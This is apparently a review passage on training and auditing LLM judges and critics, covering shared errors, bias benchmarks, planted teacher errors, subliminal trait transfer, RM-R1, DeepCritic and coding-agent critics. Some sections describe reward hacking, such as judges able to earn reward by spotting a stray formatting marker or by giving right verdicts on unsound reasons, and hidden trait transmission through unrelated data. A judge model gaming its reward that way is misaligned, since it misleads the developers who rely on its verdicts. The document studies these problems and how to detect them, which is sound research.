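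Judge models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three general-purpose models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with an expected 50.3%. Some of these errors may be differences in convention, since Jev and all three models gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the seven panels with graded scales. If the standard used to assess the judges is wrong or unusually lenient, good judges will appear to make the same errors.

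Two controls can show whether a student misses the same flaws as its teacher because of its training or because those flaws are hard to find. The first is to test the student's base model before it is trained on the teacher's critiques. If the base model already misses 17 of the 20 flaws the teacher missed, and the trained student misses 18, training can explain little of the overlap. The second is to train another student from the same base model on a different teacher's critiques, then compare the two students on flaws that only one of the teachers caught. If training causes the shared misses, each student should tend to match its own teacher on these flaws.

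Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, used versions of both controls in particle physics. They trained five small models to identify whether a spray of particles came from a top quark, with each of six teachers and also without one. In all 30 pairings, the student shared more of its teacher's false positives than the same small model trained without a teacher did. When two teachers disagreed about a spray that did not come from a top quark, a student was more likely to misclassify it if its own teacher had.

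Even so, learning from a teacher removed more mistakes than it added. Agarwal and colleagues trained their students on the true labels as well as the teacher's probabilities, so the students could learn when the teacher was wrong. A critic trained only on its teacher's text has no true labels to correct the teacher's mistakes, so it could add more mistakes relative to the number it removes.

### An audit of dependence between models

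In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed measures that adjust for difficulty. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology to 18 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They estimated dependence from the models' errors on these questions, then checked whether it predicted errors in judging.

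Their first measure, the behavioural entanglement index (BEI), shows how often models $i$ and $j$ fail together beyond what the difficulty of the questions predicts. Each question gets the value

$$(f_i f_j-p_i p_j)\,(1-d)^w$$

and BEI is the average over all questions. Here $f_i$ is 1 if model $i$ gets the question wrong and 0 otherwise. The difficulty $d$ is the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong, and $p_i$ is the chance of failure that a fitted curve predicts for model $i$ at that difficulty. A larger $w$ gives more weight to easy questions.

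Suppose $w$ is 1, only 2 of the other 16 models fail a question, and the pair's predicted chances of failure are 10% and 15%, which makes the expected chance of a joint failure 1.5%. If both do fail, the question's value is 0.985 × 0.875, or about 0.86. If 14 of the 16 fail and the predicted chances are 85% and 90%, the value of a joint failure is only about 0.03.

The second measure, cumulative information gain (CIG), checks whether two models that fail together choose the same wrong option. Let $c_t$ be the chance that they do so merely because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and let $Z_t$ be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each joint failure contributes

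$$-\ln c_t\,(Z_t-c_t)$$

If nine wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, $c_t$ is 1/9 and a match contributes 1.95. If one option attracts 80% of wrong answers and the other eight split the rest equally, a match contributes only 0.16. For critics, the equivalent would be two models inventing the same fault in a sound answer.

On both measures, the strongest link was between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Of the ten strongest BEI pairs, six were within the Llama or Qwen family and four paired a Llama model with a Qwen model. Links between models from different companies were more common on CIG, where the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was 0.0525, essentially the same as the 0.0523 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Similar failures are therefore common both among related models and among models from competing companies. Kuai and colleagues mention distillation, shared training text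 and similar fine-tuning as possible causes, but they acknowledge that their audit can't determine which is responsible, and they didn't test any distilled critics.

BEI also reduces difficulty to one number. Two models that are both weak in genetics, for example, will fail on the same items more often than that number predicts, even if neither influenced the other.

### From shared errors to wrong approvals

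Three of the models, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, then judged answers to 1,000 other questions in law and business. Kuai and colleagues measured over-endorsement through precision, the share of the answers a judge approves that are correct. If a judge's precision is 90% overall but 82% on one model's answers, the judge over-endorses that model by 8 points. Over-endorsement rose with dependence; the rank correlation was 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG. On a set of maths problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

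*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mechanism that fits this result, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. In that paper, judges consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

But precision also depends on how good the judged model is. If a judge approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, its precision is 95% for a model that is right 85% of the time and 79% for one that is right 55% of the time. Weaker models also have more joint failures that BEI and CIG can detect, so weakness could produce part of the correlation without any special link between judge and model. None of the reported correlations adjusts for the judged model's accuracy. The BEI figures also come from the best of six values of $w$. With no extra weight on easy questions, the correlations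 were 0.29 and 0.03.

Kuai and colleagues also propose a correction for panels of judges, in which judge $m$ gets a weight proportional to

$$q_m^{\kappa}\,\exp(-\eta_1 R_m-\eta_2 T_m)$$

Here $q_m$ is the judge's competence on a calibration set, $R_m$ is its average dependence on the other judges, and $T_m$ is its dependence on the model being judged. The calibration set also determines $\kappa$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. If the two penalties add up to 0.7, the judge's weight falls by about half before the weights are rescaled.

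A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time, and the corrected vote was right 88.2% of the time. Weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so correcting for dependence added only 0.1 points. No set of weights can recover a flaw that every judge missed. Rao and Callison-Burch met the same limit when they passed Jev's less confident verdicts to a second model, which came from its vendor's cheaper tier. Even with the best cut-off chosen in hindsight, this approach beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

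### Fine-tuned and prompted judges under injected biases

Two studies compare fine-tuned judges with prompted general-purpose models, and both mostly test for biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They started with pairs in which people had picked the better answer, then added a misleading cue. To test for deference to authority, for example, they had a model add citations to the worse answer and remove them from the better one. In their illustration, an answer that claims 0.11 is greater than 0.9 cites an invented book on numbers. For pairs with rewritten answers or added identity cues, they kept only those in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer people had picked.

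Their main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present. The rate excludes verdicts that were wrong from the start, so it separates bias from inability. But this also excludes any flaw the judge missed in the original pair, so the rate can't detect blind spots.

The last column below gives the net loss of accuracy, which also counts wrong verdicts that became right.

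| Judge | Accuracy before the cue | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Net loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 83.9% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 75.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 71.8% | 26.9% | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 69.1% | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Selene 1 Mini 8B, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 23.9% | 14.4 |
| JudgeLM 7B, fine-tuned | 53.4% | 31.6% | 10.7 |
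| Auto-J 13B, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 38.5% | 21.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, fine-tuned | 66.1% | 42.4% | 20.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose judges are more robust and that current fine-tuning may encourage reliance on superficial cues. The table supports the first claim better than the second. GPT-3.5, which they prompted without fine-tuning, lost as much accuracy as Auto-J, while Selene, a fine-tuned judge built on the newer Llama 3.1, was about as resistant to the cues as Qwen3 8B on the main measure. The age and strength of the starting model could explain much of the pattern. JudgeLM's rate is hard to interpret because its original accuracy was close to chance, and correct answers reached by guessing flip easily.

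The students' weaknesses also differed. Added detail, such as figures and technical terms, overturned 75.1% of Auto-J's correct verdicts and 68.6% of Prometheus 2's, but only 30.7% of JudgeLM's. All three learned from versions of GPT-4, so their teacher can't fully explain these weaknesses.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models for 11 biases by having them score answers one at a time from 1 to 10. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions of 50 good answers, and it also rewrote any good answer that it scored below 9. One of the 11 alterations added a factual error, which tests whether a judge misses a flaw more than whether it is biased. The error lowered the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 4.00, and the average Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave from 8.96 to 3.22, so neither model consistently missed such errors.

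Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 clean answers and another on 50 altered ones, and had GPT-4o and JudgeLM score both models' answers to new questions. GPT-4o scored the model trained on clean answers higher, 8.86 to 8.46, while JudgeLM scored the model trained on altered answers slightly higher, 8.57 to 8.51. They suggest that JudgeLM gives higher scores to the style of the altered answers. On two sets of difficult exam questions, however, JudgeLM also scored the model trained on clean answers higher, by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

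Neither study can trace a difference to a teacher, because neither tested the GPT-4 versions that taught JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, or the models those students started from. GPT-4o comes from the same company as GPT-4, but it did not write JudgeLM's training data. Liu and colleagues' experiment with two teachers did isolate a teacher's effect on how often students preferred attractive but wrong answers written by GPT-4. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on the same data make similar errors, but did not test whether the teacher makes them too.

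### An omission planted in the teacher

Researchers can also plant an error in the teacher and see whether the student learns it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ErrOPD* with a task where the model must score each of eight items, such as products found by a shopping search. They trained teachers to stop after the seventh item about a fifth of the time, a mistake their students almost never made beforehand.

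The study compared ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs with two forms of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the output and the teacher supplies a correction at each token. The forward form pushes the student towards the token the teacher would have chosen. The reverse form raises or lowers the probability of the token the student wrote. The last three columns of the table show how far each method raised the student's omission rate, in percentage points.

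| Student and teacher | Teacher's omission rate | Ordinary fine-tuning | Forward form | Reverse form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B from Olmo 3.1 32B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text, the method behind most distilled critics, passed on the omission at about the teacher's own rate. The reverse form did not within 42 training steps. If $p$ is the student's chance of making the error and $q$ the teacher's, the pressure to adopt it is roughly proportional to

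$$p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

in the reverse form and to $q-p$ in the forward form. When $p$ is close to zero, the first expression is tiny however often the teacher errs. This protection is temporary. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the omission, and students that already made it on as few as 0.1–0.3% of samples acquired it within 42.

The planted error occurs at random, regardless of what the eighth item is. A student that copies it learns only how often to make it, so it will mostly drop the last item from different lists than its teacher does. A critic's blind spot depends on content, since the critic misses the dosage error every time. Fine-tuning probably passes on a blind spot at least as easily as a random error, because none of the training critiques would report the dosage error, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

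They also found that Qwen3's usual test setting, which always picks the most likely next token, hid the omission almost completely. Anyone checking a student critic for inherited errors should therefore sample several critiques of each answer.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits from text unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell the teacher in a system prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

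Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's traits did not transfer through unrelated data when the student came from a different base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same limit for a skill. A Qwen model trained on another copy's answers to unrelated requests improved at counting letters by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. In the test across different models, a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that this happens because the teacher's trait slightly shifts which numbers it writes, and only a student with nearly the same internal structure will reproduce that shift by acquiring the same trait.

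The effect also depends on the training method and the prompt. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all of the model's weights. In one test, a student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, against 8.9% before training.

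Judges can also pass on traits to the models they help train. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can pass on its preference for certain animals through its scores for unrelated lists of words or numbers. In most of those experiments, the judge was built on the student's own base model. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found no significant transmission from a judge that stated its choices in text when the judge had been given the trait only through a system prompt.

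JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus had GPT-4 as their teacher but started from Llama or Mistral models, so subliminal learning is unlikely to make them miss the same flaws as GPT-4. If they do miss the same flaws, the more likely cause is the visible content of the critiques, including what those critiques leave out. Subliminal learning is a greater risk when a developer turns a model into a critic and then trains a fresh copy of the same model on its critiques. Paraphrasing the critiques first should remove most of a hidden signal, since paraphrasing destroyed it in earlier experiments, but it can't supply criticisms that the teacher never made.

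## RM-R1 and DeepCritic: reinforcement learning after copying a teacher

Training a student model only to copy its teacher's critiques doesn't reward it for reporting flaws the teacher missed. Since 2025, many developers have therefore used copying as a short first stage. In the second stage, the student writes its own critiques, and reinforcement learning rewards those whose verdict matches a known label, regardless of what the teacher would have written.

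The first stage mainly teaches the form of the task. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, found that untrained base models reasoned poorly and often failed to end a critique with a verdict in the required format. A critique without a readable verdict can't earn a reward. They had GPT-5 write 1,885 critiques of answers to maths problems, discarded those with a wrong verdict or bad formatting, and fine-tuned the models on the remaining 1,339 before starting reinforcement learning.

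The labels in the second stage need to be balanced. The models in that experiment produced more wrong answers than right ones, so a critic could earn most of the reward by calling every answer wrong. Keeping one right and one wrong answer per question, instead of a random sample, raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter critic's verdicts from 74.9% to 78.6%.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

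The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several critiques of the same work with one another. Suppose a student judge has to choose between two answers to the train question, "16:05" and the correct "16:15". It writes seven critiques, the number *RM-R1* uses. Five of them pick 16:15 and earn a reward of +1, and two pick 16:05 and earn −1. Each critique's advantage is its reward $r_i$ relative to the group:

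$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each correct critique gets an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. If only two of the seven were correct, those two would get +1.58 each and the other five −0.63, so a correct critique gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If all seven reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that pair. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as +1 and −1, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

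For a group of $G$ critiques $y_i$, training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\right)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability when the student wrote it. Once a rewarded token has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit until the student writes new critiques. The KL term penalizes differences from the model at the start of this stage.

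All tokens in a critique share one advantage. A critique that picks 16:15 by correctly adding 35 minutes to 15:40 gets the same advantage, +0.63, as one that picks it because the answer "sounds more confident".

### RM-R1

RM-R1 is a family of judges that reason at length before choosing between two answers. The main versions start from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Training uses about 72,000 labelled pairs on chat, safety, maths and code, with 8,700 for copying a teacher and 64,000 for reinforcement learning.

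Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first version of the reasoning traces. About a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat questions. OpenAI's o3 then received each faulty trace and the right answer, and wrote a corrected one.

RM-R1 prompts the judge to sort each question into one of two types. For questions involving maths, code or specialist knowledge, the judge first solves the problem itself, then compares both answers with its solution. For chat questions, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it to the answers. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test with about 3,000 pairs of answers.

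| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Copying alone | – | – | – | – | 89.0% |
| Reinforcement alone, plain prompt | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement alone, full prompt | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Copying, then reinforcement | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

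*RM-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but with the same prompt, it delivered 5.0 of the 5.6 points that the full recipe gained, and the remaining 0.6 could be chance. Copying a teacher first helped most on ordinary chat, by 3 points, and slightly hurt reasoning. That is plausible, since a student can check a maths answer against its own solution but has to be taught what makes a chat answer good. Copying also made training steadier. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter model's reward dropped sharply near the end of the run.

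Reinforcement learning after copying the teacher raised the average score on RewardBench and two other tests from 79.2% to 81.2%. Training on the teacher's written reasoning also helped, although it had not for Auto-J. A student trained on only the verdicts from the same roughly 9,000 examples averaged 76.6%, compared with 79.2% for the student that copied the reasoning.

It isn't known whether RM-R1 outperformed its teachers, because its developers didn't test Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3 as judges. It beat GPT-4o on two of the three tests and came within a point of it on the third.

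The "known" labels also deserve some suspicion. Some of the code data came from deliberately inserting bugs into working programs, and the chat data included OffsetBias, which contains deliberately constructed bad answers. The developers discarded one source, which made up about 30% of a large public data set, because every rejected answer in it contained a stray formatting marker and no accepted answer did. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs just by looking for the marker.

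### DeepCritic

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that checks a maths solution step by step and reports the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. (This is a different team from the one that used GPT-5.) The student was Qwen2.5 7B, and the teacher was Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from the same family.

The copying stage used solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which people had labelled each step as right or wrong. Asked to review a whole solution at once, the teacher tended to repeat the solution's reasoning and approve it. The team therefore built each critique in stages:

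1. The teacher criticises one specified step.
2. It then checks that step by another method, or looks for mistakes in its own first critique. It does this 16 times, and the team picks at random one attempt whose verdict matches the human label.
3. If any step has no matching verdict, the whole solution is dropped.
4. The teacher merges the two critiques of each step into one text that reads as if a single critic had paused and checked its work.

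This left about 4,500 solutions with 27,806 step critiques. In 1,303 of those, the first critique was wrong and the second corrected it. The correction mattered most for faulty steps, where the first critique had approved 565 of 4,100.

Allowing 16 attempts makes the filter lenient. If the teacher has a 10% chance of judging a step correctly, at least one of 16 independent attempts will match the label 81% of the time. Some of the critiques that pass the filter probably reached the right verdict by luck.

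For the second stage, the team compared two sources of labels, 40,700 more human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and 14,200 solutions that they labelled automatically, using problems with known final answers. To label a solution automatically, they cut it off after each step and had Qwen2.5 7B finish it several times. If six of eight attempts succeed after step 3, but none do after step 4 or any later step, step 4 is labelled the first error. The method can mislabel a correct step if the 7-billion-parameter model can't finish the solution from there, but it needs neither human graders nor a stronger model.

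The student wrote eight critiques per solution, and GRPO rewarded those that identified the right step. The main measure is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of how often the critic finds the first error in a wrong solution and how often it accepts a correct one. The table shows results averaged over six test sets.

| Critic | Finds the first error | Passes correct solutions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
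| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 21.9% | 83.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepCritic, copying only | 40.6% | 82.3% | 54.1 |
| DeepCritic, then automatic labels | 53.4% | 78.5% | 63.5 |
| DeepCritic, then human labels | 56.9% | 81.9% | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, the teacher | 39.9% | 92.6% | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 87.7% | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 50.3% | 87.2% | 63.4 |

Copying the teacher brought the student up to the teacher's level at finding errors. Reinforcement learning with human labels then raised its error detection by 16 points without increasing false alarms. The final critic found far more errors than its teacher or GPT-4o, but it also faulted 18% of correct solutions, compared with 7% for the teacher, so which of the two is the better critic depends on how much harm false alarms do.

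The last row shows a reasoning model of the same size that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions but not as a critic. It nearly matched the version of DeepCritic with automatic labels. With voting over eight critiques, it scored 69.9, against 70.5 for the version with human labels. Much of what DeepCritic learned may therefore be careful mathematical reasoning in general.

### How a student can pass its teacher

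In reinforcement learning, a critique that contradicts the teacher earns the full reward if it matches the label, so the quality of the labels becomes the limit on the student. The clearest example is DeepCritic, whose automatic labels came from known final answers and a model no larger than the student. The student trained on these labels still did much better than a teacher ten times its size.

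*RM-R1* formalises a related argument. Suppose the teacher relies on a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer, that gives the wrong verdict on a share $\delta$ of all pairs. Developers usually discard teacher critiques with wrong verdicts, so the shortcut fails on only a smaller share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs left for copying. If they keep 80% of the pairs, and the shortcut fails on 1% of those and 46% of the rest, then $\varepsilon$ is 1% and

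$$\delta = 0.8\times 0.01+0.2\times 0.46 = 0.10$$

Dropping the shortcut improves the student's verdicts on 1% of the copying data and 10% of the reinforcement learning pairs, so a ten times larger share of the examples in the second stage favors removing it. This argument fits DeepCritic, which filtered its data, better than RM-R1, which had o3 rewrite the faulty traces instead of leaving those pairs out.

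Reinforcement learning also can't reward the right verdict if the student never reaches it. If each critique has a 5% chance of locating an obscure error, a group of eight contains at least one success only 34% of the time. The other groups give no update. This may be why the starting model matters so much, and reinforcement learning is therefore least able to teach the student to catch the kinds of errors it always misses.

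### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

A judge can easily pick the better of two answers by luck. Suppose it finds the real difference in 40% of its critiques and guesses in the other 60%. Half the guesses are right, so 30 of every 70 rewarded critiques have no sound basis. The first wrong step among many is harder to guess, but naming it correctly doesn't guarantee a sound critique either.

The opening example in the DeepCritic paper illustrates this. The problem asks for four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. With $x$ as the smallest, the solution writes the sum as $4x+12=y^2$ and correctly claims that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. Since $x$ is even, $y^2$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so $y$ is twice an odd number and both terms are multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, the two terms are 4 and 8. Yang and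 colleagues nevertheless mark the claim as an error, and their critic rejects it at length, arguing that $y$ only has to be even. One could fault the step for not proving its claim, but the critique leaves out the condition that $x$ is even and calls a true statement false, and it would still have earned the full reward.

RM-R1's showcase example contains a smaller error. The model compares two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms and gives accuracy the most weight, but then marks one list down for including vision loss, which is a known complication of the disease.

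*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such cases are. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each labelled pair, summarising human reviewers' reasons where these existed. It then checked whether a judge's reasons included the decisive point. The table shows accuracy and the share of correct verdicts whose reasons failed that check. The results are for HelpSteer3, a set of pairs with human reviews, and RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

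| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Correct but reasons fail | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Correct but reasons fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 93.1% | 5.1% |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5 | 75.1% | 32.9% | 87.1% | 18.3% |
| RM-R1 32B, from a DeepSeek-R1 student | 73.2% | 50.7% | 84.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% |
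| Qwen3 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% |

On HelpSteer3, the accuracy of these judges differs by at most 7 points, but their reasons fail the check at rates from 12% to 51%. Rewarding only verdicts made Qwen3 14B slightly more accurate but its reasons clearly worse, while the reasons from the 8-billion-parameter version hardly changed. A good critique can still fail the check, because several good reasons can support the same verdict and which one counts depends on Gemini's preferences.

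*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* similarly found that training on verdicts alone lowered the share of human reasons that the judge found from 25% to 21%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. Careful checking takes more work than vague praise, and when both earn the same reward, training does nothing to preserve the checking.

A judge that gives bad reasons can harm the model it trains. Lai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 8B with two judges of nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3 14B and the specialised RRM-32B. RRM-32B's reasons failed the check much more often. Rewards rose in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B got worse on outside tests while the other improved.

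### Newer judges that reward reasons

Several judges from 2026 start from models that already reason well, skip training on a teacher's critiques, and add a reward for the reasons behind a verdict. In R-Align, a critique gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second model finds that its reasons match a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these explanations, so a stronger model still shapes the student. A Qwen3 8B model trained with the resulting 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 when trained with the judge rewarded only for verdicts.

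*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewards the judge with its verdict score multiplied by a score for how well its reasons match human ones. When only the reasons were rewarded, the judge started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. With the combined reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors. This was the highest score among the open judges compared, above 84.9% for verdict-only training and 83.9% for the best RM-R1. The model also scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, though newer general-purpose open models have reached about 90% there under somewhat different scoring.

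Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, spread a small number of them further. They had 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label. A helper model learned from the first group to list the key points that a good critique should cover, and then did so for the second group as well. Another helper marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the three counts, the critique's quality is

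$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique scores 6/9, or 0.67, if it matches three points, misses one and misstates one. The score adds to the reward only if the verdict is right.

The same list helps when every verdict in a group is wrong, which normally leaves GRPO with no difference in rewards to learn from. The student revises one failed critique using the marked points, without being told which answer is better. If the new verdict is right, the revision joins the group, so the rewards differ. Li and colleagues report gains over verdict-only GRPO on all seven of their tests, with students of 4 and 12 billion parameters. Both helpers are needed only during training.

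### Keeping critiques that lead to a correct revision

Another way to test a critique is to see whether it helps the model that wrote the answer revise it. Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B revise its answers to 500 maths problems using DeepCritic's critiques. Revision raised accuracy from 77.0% to 82.0%, correcting 7% of the answers and making 2% wrong. Critiques from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy to 76.2%.

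Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, turned this test into a filter for training data. Unlike in the usual setup, the critic in their on-policy critique distillation is weaker than the student, and the student learns to answer questions rather than to criticise answers. In each round, the student answers a question, the critic criticises the answer, and the student revises it. A critique stays in the data only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The student then learns to predict without the critique what it would have predicted with it.

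The second check is necessary because a model can revise successfully for reasons unrelated to the critique. On IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as length limits, Phi-4 produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 77.8% of items. With a critique and revision for each attempt, this rose to 90.8%. Reusing one randomly chosen critique for all 16 attempts at an item still gave 88.5%, and using critiques that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one gave 88.0%. Most of the gain evidently came from having a second attempt. The choice of critique mattered more on difficult science questions, where critiques written for each attempt gave 90.4% and the harmful ones gave 83.3%, about the same as without revision.

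The filter also accepts a critique of an answer that was already correct, as long as the revised answer is still correct. Comparing each revision with one made without a critique would better measure the critique's effect.

A critic can also pass the test by giving away the solution. In the DeepCritic experiment, the DeepSeek-R1 student often ignored instructions to stop at the first error and solved the problem itself. Revisions based on its output reached 83.4%, the highest score, but Yang and colleagues reported this result separately because it partly measured the critic's ability to solve the problems.

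Training on the filtered critiques raised Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a small Qwen3 model improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the last round. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques provide less reliable guidance in science, where every step of an answer has to be right.

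## Critics for coding agents and machine-learning experiments

Code and machine-learning experiments can be run to get outcome labels. A test suite shows whether a repair to a program works, and a training run shows whether a change to a model raises its score. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to advise a coding agent while it works, and uses test results only to measure whether the advice helped. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a change to a machine-learning solution will help before anyone runs it. The paper uses measured results to select the training critiques and to reward the critic.

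### Advice for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on a program by running commands, reading their output and editing files. Agents often repeat a command that keeps failing or stick with a wrong early guess. Gandhi and colleagues use a critic to comment on the agent's work. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads the agent's progress and its own earlier advice, then adds a comment for the agent to read. The agent can take at most 150 steps.

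The teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating steps, misunderstanding the problem and not checking the work. For each error it found, it gave one sentence of evidence and one of advice. It then rated the run as on track or in need of correction and added one or two sentences of overall guidance. The prompt forbade code, commands and hints about where in the code to look. After step 100, the critic was also instructed to favour submitting finished work before the agent ran out of steps.

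In one test case, an agent kept running an editing command that inserted a new method at every matching line, so each attempt added more duplicates. The trained critic reported the repetition and the poor choice of tool, and told the agent to rewrite the file another way. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct repair. An untrained 8-billion-parameter critic was much less discerning. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures by the agent to check its work, and it usually advised running a test.

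For the training data, Claude commented on two agents' attempts at 500 programming tasks. One agent's attempts yielded 4,532 examples, and the other's yielded a similar number. The students, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce Claude's comments.

### Why critiques from failed runs stayed in the data

Gandhi and colleagues removed critiques that were empty or lacked the expected headings. These were mostly technical failures, and a student model would have learned to copy them as faithfully as the good examples. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model followed the expected format in only 43.4% of its critiques, compared with 85.8% after training.

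They kept critiques whether or not the agent solved the task, because success depends more on the agent than on the critic. Their later results support this. Qwen3-Next, one of the two agents in the training data, failed 62% of the test tasks even with Claude's advice. Keeping only successful runs would have thrown out much good advice that a weak agent couldn't carry out. It would also have favoured easy tasks, where a critic has less to find, and kept bad advice that the agent was right to ignore.

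No step checked whether the advice was right, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their critics inherit the teacher's limitations. A fairer filter would restart the agent several times from the same point, with and without each comment, and keep the comments that raise its success rate, but this would take many runs per comment.

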